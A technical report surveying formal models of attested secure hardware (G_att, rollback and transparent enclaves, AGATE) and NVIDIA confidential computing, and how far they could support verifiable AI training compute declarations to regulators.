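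The regulator needs all of outp to verify σ, which is inconvenient if the program also outputs the trained model. *Ekiden* (2018), a design for running smart contracts confidentially, changes G_att slightly so that a program can return two outputs, with the signature covering only one. A training program could then give its owner the model weights and sign only the total.

### Memory that the owner cannot reset

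Pass and colleagues first show how powerful attested execution is by using it to build stateful obfuscation. Obfuscating a program turns it into a form that others can run without learning anything beyond its outputs. A stateful program also keeps secret memory between runs.

In the paper's example, a hospital places a sensitive database on a cloud server, and an analyst sends it statistical queries. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the program must refuse to answer once the budget is gone. The server could copy ordinary software and restart it with a full budget. With G_att, the server can't reset the enclave's memory, and a newly installed copy of the program would not contain the hospital's data. Assuming secure key exchange exists, the hospital can set this up without further interaction. The paper proves that stateful obfuscation is otherwise impossible, even with an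 idealised form of program obfuscation or with hardware tokens that keep no memory.

This would help a developer who worries that a regulator will ask too many questions. The developer could send its training record to an enclave on the regulator's machine, where the program would stop after the agreed number of answers. The regulator could not restart the count, as long as its chip behaves like G_att and cannot be rewound.

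### When one party has no chip

Two-party computation lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning nothing except the result. Pass and colleagues prove that if one party lacks a secure processor, UC-secure two-party computation of general functions is impossible without additional setup, even if the other party has a chip that can run any program in secret.

Part of the reason is deniability, a problem with shared setup that Canetti and colleagues identified in 2007. Suppose an honest party with a chip sends an attestation to a corrupt party without one. The environment can get the attestation from the corrupt party and check it with mpk. In the ideal world, the simulator has to produce an attestation that passes the same check without the honest party's help. But it can use G_att only through corrupt parties, and this corrupt party is not on the registry. The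 simulator would have to forge a signature, so the environment can distinguish the real world from the ideal one.

The corrupt party can show the attestation to anyone as proof that some honest chip owner took part. If both parties have chips, the attestation no longer proves this, because the corrupt party could have obtained the same signature from its own chip.

This argument applies only to protocols that send attestations, so the paper adds another that covers every protocol, adapting Canetti and Fischlin's argument about extracting the value inside a commitment. Suppose the committer is corrupt and has no chip, while the honest receiver has one. The receiver can then call G_att, but the simulator can't. If the simulator can still extract the value from the committer's messages, so can the real receiver, and the commitment fails to hide the value.

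The problem would disappear if each protocol had its own private copy of G_att. The simulator could then simulate G_att and give itself a trapdoor. But manufacturers would need a new key pair for every protocol, even for two applications belonging to the same user, and they don't sell chips that way.

### Protocols that work

When both parties have chips, the impossibility no longer holds, and Pass and colleagues give a protocol for computing any function f.

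1. Each party installs a program that contains f and the names of both parties. The two enclaves exchange signed messages to agree on a secret key, and each party checks that the other's message came from the right program in the right session.
2. Each party gives its input to its own enclave, which encrypts it with the shared key. The parties then exchange the encrypted inputs.
3. Each enclave decrypts the other party's input, computes f and gives the result to its owner.

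The simulator can learn a corrupt party's input from what that party sends to its own enclave. Making that enclave return the right result is harder, because the simulator does not know the honest party's input and has encrypted a dummy value in its place. The program therefore has a backdoor, an extra input v. The enclave returns f's true result if v is empty, and otherwise returns v with a genuine signature. Honest parties always leave v empty, and a corrupt party that fills it in changes only the output it receives from its own enclave.

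The protocol also uses a fixed number of cryptographic operations however long f takes to run, because the enclaves do the rest of the work as ordinary computation. Existing protocols that use cryptography alone need cryptographic work at least proportional to f's running time, which would be prohibitive for anything resembling a training run.

For the more common case, where the server has a chip and the clients do not, the paper adds an augmented common reference string. This global setup provides a public string and lets each party request an identity key, which is a signature on the party's name under a master secret key. Honest parties never request their keys. The keys exist so that the simulator can request the corrupt parties' keys and use them to operate backdoors in the enclave program.

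Each client encrypts its input for the server's enclave and checks that the enclave received it. Once all the clients have confirmed this, the enclave computes the result and encrypts a copy for each of them. Anyone with a client's identity key could extract that client's input or replace its output, but nobody in the real world has an honest client's key.

To keep the server's participation deniable, the protocol never sends attestations openly. Instead, the server proves that it knows either a valid attestation or the recipient's identity key, without revealing which. An honest recipient knows it never requested its identity key, so the proof convinces it that the attestation exists. The proof doesn't convince an outsider, because the recipient could have requested the key and produced the proof itself.

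Someone has to hold the system's master key, and the paper suggests a trusted third party, possibly the chip maker. G_att can't do this because an attestation showing how it had generated the string would itself be evidence that an honest party had taken part.

These protocols assume secure channels, and the paper states its results for attackers who choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol begins. Such a proof would not cover a provider that starts a training run honestly and decides to cheat halfway through.

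### Clocks and fairness

A two-party protocol is fair if neither party can learn the result and then prevent the other from learning it. Richard Cleve showed in 1986 that fairness is impossible in general, because one party usually learns the result first and can then stop responding. Pass and colleagues note that the impossibility still holds for chips without trusted clocks.

If both parties have chips with clocks, the enclaves can compute the result and schedule its release to their owners for round 2ᵏ, which is impractically far in the future. The enclaves then exchange acknowledgments, and each enclave halves its waiting time whenever it receives one. After k turns, honest parties get their results.

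When k = 20, the wait begins at about a million rounds. Suppose a cheater cuts the connection when its own enclave's wait is down to 1,024 rounds and the other enclave's is still 2,048. The honest party then gets its result later than the cheater, but waits at most twice as long. The paper proves that, in general, a corrupt party that learns the result by round r cannot stop the honest party from learning it by round 2r.

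If only one party has a secure processor with a clock, some functions cannot be computed fairly. The other party can skip ahead in its own program and immediately compute whatever it would have computed later. The proof takes a protocol for exchanging signatures on a contract and removes its messages one by one, starting from the last. If the original protocol is fair, each shortened version must be fair too. Once no messages remain, the two parties would have to forge each other's signatures.

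One clock does make some new tasks possible, such as a fair coin toss. The server's enclave sends the client an encrypted coin in round 3, but does not show it to the server until round 4. If the coin fails to arrive, the client tosses its own. The server can still interrupt the protocol, but it must decide whether to do so before it sees the outcome. This construction also uses the augmented reference string.

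Fairness matters little when a provider reports to a regulator, but it would matter more if two governments agreed to exchange compute totals and neither wanted to reveal its own first.

### Applying the theorems to compute declarations

Pass and colleagues do not discuss compute declarations, so the conclusions below are interpretations of their theorems, not results proved in the paper.

The impossibility proof depends on a side effect that regulators may want, namely evidence that outsiders can check. A functionality for declarations could explicitly permit this. Canetti, Shahaf and Vald (2016) did so for a related task in *Universally Composable Authentication and Key-Exchange with Global PKI*, relaxing the ideal specification for authenticating messages with public keys. They argued that earlier treatments often imposed unnecessary requirements, including a strong form of non-transferability.

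Permitting transferable evidence would answer the deniability argument but not the extraction argument, which applies when a party without a chip has a secret input. The extraction argument would still apply to a regulator without a chip that wants to run secret tests on a developer's data. It may not apply if the regulator contributes nothing secret and only receives a total, though someone would still have to prove the protocol secure.

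Developers may instead want to show a regulator the total in confidence, without creating evidence for anyone else. A deniable protocol may not be enough. Messaging systems such as Signal are designed so that neither participant can prove to outsiders what the other said, but Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019), in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, showed that a participant can use attested hardware to get around this protection.

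The security theorem for the two-chip protocol does not cover declarations. In that protocol, each party trusts only the result from its own enclave and ignores the signature on it, whereas a declaration is a result that the provider's enclave produces for somebody else. Suppose the provider's true total is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider could enter 8 × 10²⁴ through the backdoor v, and its enclave would return that number with a genuine signature. This does no harm in the original setting, where the regulator's own enclave still gives the regulator the correct result, but the signed number would be worthless as a declaration. A version without the backdoor might be suitable, but the existing proof would not apply to it.

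The single-chip protocol is closer to what a regulator needs, because it delivers results to clients that have no chip. A corrupt provider running the server could not replace the regulator's result without the regulator's identity key. But the regulator would have to trust whoever issues those keys, and could not use the result to convince a court.

Neither protocol checks that the parties' inputs are true. The ideal functionality for two-party computation lets a corrupt party choose any input, so a provider could submit an invented training log and receive a correctly computed total for it. Attestation would help more if the enclave did the training itself, since the count would then be of work the program had done.

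### Which chip signed?

The basic version of G_att provides anonymous attestation, as Intel's SGX originally did using a form of group signature. A verifier learns that some registered chip signed, but not which one. The enclave identifier doesn't distinguish chips, because it identifies an installed program and one chip can install many. A hundred valid signatures with different identifiers could therefore come from a hundred chips or from one.

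Compute accounting therefore needs more than anonymous attestation. To compare declared workloads with the capacity of the known chips, a verifier must know which chips did the work and avoid counting the same chip-hours twice.

In non-anonymous attestation, each chip has its own long-term signing key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for that key. Pass and colleagues model this by adding the platform's identity to the message that G_att signs. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip appears closer to this version. Ansari, drawing on a RAND report, says its attestation relies on keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip during manufacture.

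If signatures identify the chip, the two-chip protocol is no longer secure. Its simulator imitates the honest party's enclave using the corrupt party's chip, and the signatures would reveal the substitution. According to the paper, the single-chip protocol with the augmented reference string can easily be adapted. A designer who needs to count chips should therefore start from that result or write a new proof.

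### What G_att leaves out

G_att does not measure how much computation a program performs. A program that adds two numbers and one that trains a model for a month both receive one signature per call, covering the same four items. As with SGX, any count of FLOP has to come from the program itself.

The basic version also has no clock. Martinico and Kohlweiss give a version with one, but that clock counts protocol rounds and advances only when all the registered parties agree. A regulator estimating compute from hardware needs to know how many seconds the chips ran, and converting rounds into seconds requires a further assumption.

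The registry lists parties rather than places, so a signature doesn't show which country or building a chip is in. G_att also has no procedure for revoking keys. Its secret key never leaks, so a proof that relies on G_att doesn't cover what to do if a real key leaks.

The largest omission for compute declarations is everything that happens outside an enclave, where a provider can do any amount of training without G_att recording it. Even a declared run may happen mostly outside one. Martinico and Kohlweiss mention secure access to GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) as a possible addition to the standard interface. Without it, an enclave on an ordinary processor could direct a training run but would have to rely on whatever results the GPUs returned. Baker and colleagues suggest a prover could turn on Confidential Computing for occasional tests on a small fraction of its hardware and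 leave it off for regular work. Attestations would then cover only the tests, and the verifier would need some other reason to believe the rest of the run matched them.

These omissions matter most for claims that something did not happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes signed receipts for workloads, which an operator could combine to show, for example, that certain chips ran no AI workloads in a particular month. That claim requires chip identities, calendar time and an assurance that no work is missing between the receipts, and G_att in its basic form supplies none of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an approach with the same requirements, in which an operator shows that a large enough share of its available chip-hours did not go into a large training run. A designer could add identities and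 a clock to the model, but the assurance that no work is missing would have to come from outside it.

### From the model to a real chip

Pass and colleagues don't claim that any existing processor provably realises G_att, because proving that a chip meets a formal specification was still an open research problem in 2017 and some manufacturers don't publish their designs. The paper also leaves it to each manufacturer to say which attacks its processor resists, and the theorems hold only if real attackers use no others.

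Canetti points out in a survey of setup assumptions that the strength of a UC guarantee depends on whether real systems can provide the setup it assumes. Researchers have made some progress on this question for secure processors. In *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017) gave machine-checked proofs that SGX and Sanctum, an academic design, match an abstract model of a secure platform under stated limits on the attacker. Their model differs from G_att, so the proofs don't show that either processor can replace G_att in a UC theorem. For software, Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) built Cerisier, which they describe as the first program logic for modular reasoning about systems that mix trusted, untrusted and attested code. It could help show that a program uses attestation correctly if the hardware works as specified.

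Some theorems about G_att might not hold for a chip, even if the chip provably realised G_att. *On the (Ir)Replaceability of Global Setups* (Badertscher, Hesse and Zikas, 2021) studies what happens when a real protocol replaces an ideal global setup. As Martinico and Kohlweiss explain, a proof can fail if its simulator uses a power that the ideal setup gives to attackers and the real protocol does not. The replacement is safe in some cases, such as when the simulator never uses those powers.

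In practice, the more serious problem is that real chips are weaker than G_att. Martinico and Kohlweiss (2025) doubt that any real design could meet its guarantees, given the number of side-channel and physical attacks published since TEEs first became available. They expect security claims that rest on the ideal model to fail when a specific product replaces it.

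## Formal models of hardware that leaks, rewinds or lacks features

G_att models a chip that produces genuine signatures, runs each program as written, hides the program's memory from the machine's owner, and prevents anyone from returning that memory to an earlier state. If a real chip lacks any of these properties, a proof that relies on G_att no longer applies to it, even if the protocol never needed that property. Cryptographers have therefore written weaker versions of G_att and worked out which protocols are still secure with them.

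A weaker version of the ideal functionality changes its interface with the attacker. It sends the attacker more information to model a leak, or accepts an extra instruction from the attacker to model interference. The model includes the effect of an attack but not how it is carried out, so one proof covers every attack with that effect, including undiscovered ones.

### Enclaves that cannot keep secrets

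In a transparent enclave, the machine's owner sees everything in the program's memory, including any random numbers it draws. The owner can't alter the program or its results, and the key that signs attestations stays secret. Tramèr and others proposed this model in 2017 as a follow-up to G_att. Bhatotia, Kohlweiss and colleagues explain in *Steel* (2021) that even an enclave this weak can support useful cryptography.

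One example is a zero-knowledge proof. The prover gives its secret to an enclave on its own machine, where a program checks the secret and outputs a signed "valid". The verifier learns only that the check succeeded. The enclave leaks the secret to the machine's owner, but the owner is the prover, who already knows it.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that trains a model on its own chips. If the training program runs in a transparent enclave and counts its operations, the developer can watch the count but can't change it. The regulator receives a signed total and learns nothing about the model weights.

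The result is different when someone else owns the machine. A developer that rented chips from a cloud provider would reveal its weights to the provider. A regulator that sent secret tests to an enclave on the developer's machine would reveal the tests to the developer. The two-chip protocol of Pass and colleagues also fails, because the enclaves protect the parties' inputs with a shared key that both owners could now read.

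If the program picks random training steps for the regulator to inspect, the developer sees the choice as soon as the program makes it. The check is therefore useful only if the developer has already committed to its training log.

Transparent enclaves separate secrecy from integrity more cleanly than real chips do. In real chips, the signing key is a secret stored in hardware, so leaking it destroys integrity too. Dörre (2025), in *On (not) Trusting Trusted Hardware*, points out that users must assume nobody can break any of a manufacturer's enclaves, because an attacker needs only one insecure enclave to forge attestations. If each of a million chips independently had a one-in-a-million chance of losing its key, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. A regulator could limit the damage by using chips with individual keys and accepting signatures only from chips on a known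 list. The basic G_att has a single signing key for all chips, so it can't represent only one chip failing.

### Chips with a few safe operations

If a program can't keep a key secret from the machine's owner, the owner can read any encrypted message the program receives. Dörre, Mechler and Müller-Quade (2023), in *Practically Efficient Private Set Intersection from Trusted Hardware with Side-Channels*, therefore consider an almost-transparent enclave, a chip whose owner can see everything except some very simple cryptographic operations. A program can use a secret key in those operations without revealing the key to the owner.

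They also consider a chip that leaks all its secrets to a third party, such as the manufacturer. Such an enclave is semi-honest, or passive in the sense described earlier, because it runs programs correctly but leaks the data it handles.

For these settings, Dörre and colleagues prove the UC security of a protocol for private set intersection, which lets a party learn which items on its list also appear on another party's list, but nothing about the other party's remaining items. Dörre reports tests on lists of 2²⁴ items (about 17 million) and calls the protocol the fastest to date. Two cloud providers might use something similar to check whether both had declared the same chips.

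Neither kind of chip would protect a model's weights during ordinary training. An almost-transparent chip hides only simple operations, whereas training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the owner would see the weights as soon as the program decrypted them. With a semi-honest chip, the manufacturer would see them instead. A company might accept this from a supplier it already trusts, but a government probably would not if the supplier were based in a rival country.

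A protocol can also provide for several levels of failure. Dörre gives an example from machine learning, in which parties with separate data jointly train a decision tree. The underlying cryptography reveals a limited amount of information, and enclaves hide it. With fully secure enclaves, nothing leaks. If the enclaves reveal which parts of memory a program uses, the protocol leaks an intermediate amount. If they reveal everything, the parties are no worse off than without enclaves. The middle case is realistic because users of enclaves already accept some leaks of this kind, as Dörre and colleagues note in their slides, *PSI from Trusted Hardware with Side Channels*.

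Another approach in the dissertation requires less trust in any single chip. One computer runs an entire virtual machine and records every unpredictable event. A second computer, possibly from a different vendor, uses the recording to repeat the run and verify it. The result is secure as long as one of the two computers behaves honestly. This would suit a regulator who does not fully trust any chip maker, but repeating a whole training run would roughly double the computation required.

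### Memory that the owner can rewind

Bhatotia and colleagues weaken G_att differently. In their version, memory stays secret, but a corrupt owner can return an enclave to an earlier state, which they call a rollback. The owner can also fork an enclave by keeping several versions of it and switching between them.

The functionality replaces each enclave's single memory with a tree. The root is the empty memory at installation, and every call adds a node:

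1. The owner calls resume(eid, inp, node), where node is the name of a memory state in the tree.
2. If the owner is honest, the functionality ignores this choice and uses the most recent state. If the owner is corrupt, it uses the state that the owner chose.
3. The program runs on inp and that state. The functionality saves the new memory as a child of the chosen node, then signs and returns the output.

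An honest owner's tree is a single line, while a corrupt owner's tree can branch. The signature covers the same four items as in G_att, none of which gives a position in the tree, so the recipient can't tell from a signature whether the owner has gone back to an earlier state.

In the model, the owner can return only to points between calls. Bhatotia and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might be able to interrupt a program partway through and resume it from any instruction.

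Rollback can break Steel, the protocol that gives the paper its name. Steel provides functional encryption, in which the holder of a special key can compute one approved function of an encrypted message and learn only the result. Steel's functions can also store information from earlier messages. For example, a financial institution could base its lending rate on its members' total funds and update the rate whenever a member sent an encrypted statement. The paper proves Steel UC-secure with G_att, then gives a function for which Steel is insecure under rollback.

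This function stores a key K, uses it to answer one question, then erases K and answers no more. If the memory can be rewound, a corrupt owner can get two answers. The ideal functionality keeps its own state and never answers twice, so the simulator has no second answer to give. The simulator could make one up, but the environment may have K and the question, and would then detect the wrong answer. No simulator can avoid this, because the real protocol now allows a second answer, which the specification forbids.

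The authors argue that a memoryless version of the protocol, corresponding to an earlier design called Iron, resists rollback because its enclaves keep little state between calls.

Rollback would also defeat the query limits that protect a developer from an overly curious regulator. A regulator that can rewind the enclave holding the training record can ask unlimited yes-or-no questions about the compute total, and twenty are enough to narrow the possible range by a factor of about a million.

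### Keeping a running total

The provider's own count has a similar weakness on rewindable hardware. In the earlier program, which trains in steps of 10¹⁵ FLOP and keeps a total in memory, each step adds a node to the tree. A signed total counts only the steps on the path from the root to one node, while the chip's work includes every node. If the provider runs 600 steps, then continues from that point ten separate times for 400 steps each, the chip does 4,600 steps of work, but each of the ten final signed totals is 1,000 steps.

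A signed total is therefore still a valid minimum, because the steps on that path really took place, but it doesn't show what happened on the other branches. Asking the program to include a fresh random number no longer guarantees the latest total, because an enclave rewound to its state after step 600 could reply with a genuine, new signature on the old total.

Signing a hash of the weights together with the total would stop the provider from attaching the total after 600 steps to the finished model, because that total would be tied to the weights at step 600. The discarded branches would still be invisible, and they might have produced private training data that the EU's rules would count.

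Forbidding enclaves to rewind is impractical because large training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy of the model. Only the compute count needs protection from rewinding, since it can keep rising when the model is restored. A count below 10²⁶ fits in 87 bits.

Protecting even 87 bits is difficult. Some chips have counters that can only increase, but Bhatotia and colleagues report that these are too slow for most practical applications and wear out with frequent use. Other systems spread a counter across several machines, which adds network delays, or update it only at intervals, so the owner can still rewind between updates.

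The paper suggests giving this protection to only one enclave on each machine. In Steel, one enclave holds the secret decryption key, and the others must request it before each computation. Each of the others could store a counter with its memory and include the counter in its request. The key-holding enclave would release the key only if the counter was higher than in that enclave's previous request. An enclave in an old state would send an old counter and get no key. A training cluster might use a similar arrangement, with one protected enclave coordinating many ordinary ones. The paper leaves a formal treatment of such combinations to future work.

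### Choosing the features and the attacks

With so many versions of G_att, it is hard to say how one relates to another or which of them a protocol really needs. In *AGATE*, Martinico and Kohlweiss replace the separate versions with a modular functionality that has three parameters:

- the trusted features available to a program inside the enclave, such as a clock or storage
- the attacks that a corrupt party can carry out, such as rewinding an enclave's memory
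- the contents of the attestation, meaning the items that the signature covers.

The models described so far differ in their features and attacks roughly as follows.

| Model | Added feature | Allowed attack |
|---|---|---|
| G_att | None | None |
| G_att with a clock | Trusted clock | None |
| Transparent | None | The owner sees the memory |
| Almost-transparent | Simple cryptographic operations that stay secret | The owner sees everything else |
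| Semi-honest | None | A third party learns all secrets |
| Rollback | None | The owner returns the memory to an earlier state |

A proof can also depend on what the attestation contains. The proofs for Steel and the two-chip protocol work only if signatures don't identify the chip.

AGATE requires designers to state what they need from the hardware and which attacks they can tolerate. A compute declaration might need a real-time clock, secure access to GPUs, and storage that the owner can't rewind. A developer may be able to tolerate transparent memory if it owns its chips, but not if it rents them. AGATE describes classes of hardware instead of particular products, so someone still has to determine which settings fit a given chip.

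Martinico and Kohlweiss also show how to build stronger functionalities from weaker ones. Suppose a protocol requires a functionality G₁, but the available chip provides only a weaker one, G₂. A wrapper protocol accepts the calls meant for G₁ and carries them out on G₂, adding steps to supply what G₂ lacks. If the wrapper running on G₂ UC-realises G₁, designers can reuse it in other protocols without repeating that part of the proof.

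The example uses trusted storage to protect against rollback. The weaker chip lets a corrupt owner rewind an enclave's memory but also gives the program some storage that the owner can't rewind. The basic idea is to record in that storage which version of the memory is current. When the enclave resumes, the program compares its memory with the record and stops if the memory is out of date. The owner can still load an old state but can't get any useful output from it.

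Such a wrapper creates new problems. If a machine crashes after the program has updated the record but before it has saved the matching memory, every saved copy will be out of date. The program then needs a way to recover that doesn't also let the owner rewind it. The signature will also cover the wrapped program, so a regulator has to examine the wrapper's code as well as the training code. Extra checks can't fix some weaknesses. For instance, if the owner can see all of a program's memory, no check in the program will hide it.

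### Replacing an ideal chip with a real one

To apply any of these proofs in practice, a designer has to replace the functionality with a chip. UC's basic composition theorem doesn't cover this step because G_att is a global setup.

Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Composition with Global Subroutines*, fit shared setups such as trusted hardware into the ordinary UC framework. Let π be a protocol, F the ideal functionality it should realise and G the shared setup. They define a combined protocol M[π, G], which contains both π and G and gives the environment access to each of them. Then π realises F in the presence of G if

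M[π, G] UC-realises M[F, G].

G appears in both the real and ideal executions. The resulting composition theorem lets a designer replace F with π, but it doesn't cover replacing G with a protocol that realises it.

*On the (Ir)Replaceability of Global Setups* examines that second replacement. Suppose a protocol ψ, perhaps a chip with its supporting software, UC-realises G. Something secure with G is not necessarily secure with ψ. UC realisation ensures that an attacker can achieve nothing against ψ that would be impossible against G, but ψ may also prevent some attacks that G allows. A simulator that relies on one of those attacks then fails.

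One of the paper's examples involves a shared ledger that lets attackers reorder transactions. A protocol sorts a list of transactions by size and submits it to the ledger, while its specification requires alphabetical order. The protocol can be proved to meet this specification even though it never sorts alphabetically, because the simulator can use the attacker's power to reorder the alphabetical list by size. On a ledger that doesn't allow reordering, the proof fails because no simulator can hide the difference between the two lists.

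Making a component more private can also break a security proof. In another example, a user posts an encrypted message to a shared repository and sends the same ciphertext to several recipients. The simulator isn't given the message, but it can copy the ciphertext from the repository. If a more private repository reveals only the length of each entry, the simulator must generate a fake ciphertext instead. An attacker who later corrupts the user and obtains the key can decrypt the fake and see that the message is wrong. To restore the proof, the designer has to use a different kind of encryption or accept a weaker specification.

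The paper proves that replacement is safe if ψ and G are equivalent, meaning that attackers have the same powers over both, but describes this condition as having limited practical use. Replacement is also safe if the simulator uses G only in ways that honest parties can, or if ψ preserves the particular attacker powers that the simulator needs. Nobody can check the last two conditions by looking at G alone, because they depend on the proof.

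Designers can always replace G with ψ in the real protocol and leave G in the ideal world. This rarely helps, because the specification then describes F operating alongside hardware that doesn't exist. Such a specification can be very misleading, as the ledger example shows.

Anyone who cites a theorem about G_att to support a real compute declaration must therefore also show that the chip, perhaps with a wrapper, realises the version of G_att in the theorem, and that the theorem's simulator still works when the chip replaces G_att.

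The requirement on the simulator can stop a security proof from carrying over to better hardware. If a proof for rewindable chips relies on a simulator that uses rollback, it doesn't apply to chips that prevent rewinding. A designer who cautiously proves a protocol secure on rewindable chips therefore can't assume that it is also secure on the better ones.

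## What deployed chips and cloud services attest, and which assumptions have failed

NVIDIA's confidential computing is the closest commercial product for AI training to the attested hardware in these models. It extends a TEE to the GPUs, which do most of the computation. NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. The GPUs need a host computer whose CPU can run a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host's operator. Intel CPUs do this with TDX, and AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP.

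*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists Google Cloud, Azure and Tencent among the cloud companies that offer confidential virtual machines, which are meant to keep a customer's secrets from the cloud company. According to NVIDIA, the biggest risk for model developers is that the infrastructure's owner will steal their weights. A regulator who receives a compute declaration has a different concern, so attestation that works well for NVIDIA's customers can still leave large gaps for the regulator.

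### From the fused key to the verifier

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* together describe the chain of attestation:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU. It says that software, firmware and the host computer never have access to this key.
2. When the GPU starts, circuits on the chip check that NVIDIA signed its firmware. The hardware then prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset.
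3. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver software inside it agrees on an encryption key with the GPU's firmware.
4. The verifier supplies a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The GPU returns a report with the nonce and its measurements, signed with a key whose authority comes from the fused one. The CPU signs a separate report on the virtual machine.
5. The verifier traces the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver.
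6. If everything matches, the owner of the model or data sends the decryption keys to the virtual machine, and work can begin.

NVIDIA runs a cloud service that carries out step 5. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes this service as the most secure option. Users can also run verification software themselves, but NVIDIA still signs and hosts the reference values. Intel's own verification service checks the CPU's report but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, so it doesn't give a regulator an independent check of the GPU.

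### What the signed report contains

Suppose a provider declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sends the regulator a successful attestation for one of its GPUs. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the result. The regulator learns the GPU's model and unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its measurements match the reference values. Other fields give the nonce, the certificates' status, and whether secure boot and debugging were on. The unique identifier lets a verifier count individual chips, which compute accounting requires.

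No field in the attestation result describes the training run. The result doesn't identify the program on the GPU or give the number of operations, the start time or the duration. In the formal model, a signature from G_att covers a program and its output, so the GPU's report contains much less than the formal model's signature covers.

To get a compute total, the regulator would have to use the CPU's report, which measures the software the virtual machine started with. That software could include a training program that counts its own operations. Software inside the virtual machine can also add information to the report. Gloria Z gives the example of Tinfoil, a private AI service whose startup program collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the CPU's signed report. A training program could report its total in a similar way, but the total would be only as reliable as the program.

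The GPU could in principle count FLOP itself. Ansari, citing RAND, notes that the H100 already has performance counters that do this, and considers adapting them the cheapest route to on-chip metering. But Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables performance counters in its full confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption and makes the counters available. A regulator who wants hardware counts from the current product therefore has to accept a mode that NVIDIA intends for development.

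### Eight GPUs, or a whole rack

NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes GPU confidential computing modes with up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists multi-GPU support for the H100, H200 and B200. Ansari's April 2026 statement that GPU confidential computing did not yet support multi-GPU workloads was therefore already out of date. It relied on an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues.

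| GPUs and mode | GPUs in one virtual machine | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, standard mode | 1 | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| B200 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |

NVIDIA says it removed encryption between the Hopper GPUs to improve performance. In the mode without this encryption, attestation covers the eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them.

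Ansari's broader point still holds, because frontier training runs use far more than eight GPUs. A run on 14,400 GPUs would need 1,800 virtual machines with eight GPUs each. The regulator could verify all 1,800 and still not know whether they had worked on the same model. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the network cards and switches that connect servers, but the regulator would also need some way to combine these reports with those from the GPUs and CPUs.

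NVIDIA's next system may make this easier. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that the system would extend confidential computing to a whole rack and reach customers in the second half of the year. At 72 GPUs per rack, the same run would need 200 racks. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting the platform.

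Leaving confidential computing on appears to reduce performance only modestly. NVIDIA found that it lowered a large language model's output on B300 GPUs by between 1% and 7.5%. A regulator might therefore reasonably ask providers to use it all the time, instead of only for the occasional tests that Baker and colleagues suggested. But NVIDIA measured inference, and the effect on training across thousands of GPUs could be different.

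### Physical access and the signing keys

NVIDIA's threat model treats the operator's software as hostile but promises less protection against physical attacks by the operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks and "basic physical attacks" as in scope, and sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. NVIDIA's guide to running confidential workloads in clusters says that most physical attacks are out of scope and that the machines should be in physically secure data centers.

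NVIDIA lists among its goals stopping devices attached to a computer's internal connections, including its memory connections, from leaking data or code. But protection of the host's memory depends on the CPU maker. In October 2025, researchers with physical access broke the confidentiality of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP and obtained attestation keys. Both companies replied that such attacks were out of scope. Intel (2025) left its earlier position unchanged, while AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations.

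The researchers targeted the CPUs, but the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs failed too. They told SecurityWeek that this happened because GPU confidential computing relies on the CPU's virtual machine as its trust anchor. Keeping the GPU's key inside the GPU is therefore not enough if the host's key can be extracted from the CPU.

Key extraction is especially serious for a compute declaration because the provider has physical access to its own servers. With a host's signing key, it could produce a genuine-looking report for a training program that never ran. Revocation works when somebody discovers that a key has leaked and tells the manufacturer, but a provider that had extracted a key from its own machine would not report it.

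One commercial response is Proof of Cloud, a consortium whose members confirm that one another's servers are in cloud data centers that prevent physical access. Secret Labs, which offers confidential virtual machines, helped launch it. This could reassure customers who worry that a small hosting company keeps its servers somewhere insecure, but it would do much less to reassure a regulator who suspects the cloud provider that runs the data center.

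Marketing language can obscure these limits. The Vera Rubin announcement in GamesBeat says attestation ensures that the system is "tamper-proof". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a digital-asset company's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The Intel and AMD advisories contradict that claim for the two companies' own products, which makes them a better starting point for rules on compute declarations.

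### Trusting the manufacturer

Even if nobody extracts a key, every GPU attestation depends on NVIDIA. The company puts the keys into the chips, certifies them, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. If the regulator uses NVIDIA's verification service, the company also decides whether the evidence passes.

Gloria Z considers the origin of these keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. Anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. Gloria Z does not report that any manufacturer has done this, but a verifier who sees only valid signatures could not rule it out.

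NVIDIA's service also collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs, according to the company's privacy notice. A US regulator might welcome a record of which chips had requested attestation, but a foreign government might object to a US company learning when the government's inspectors checked a data center and which chips they looked at.

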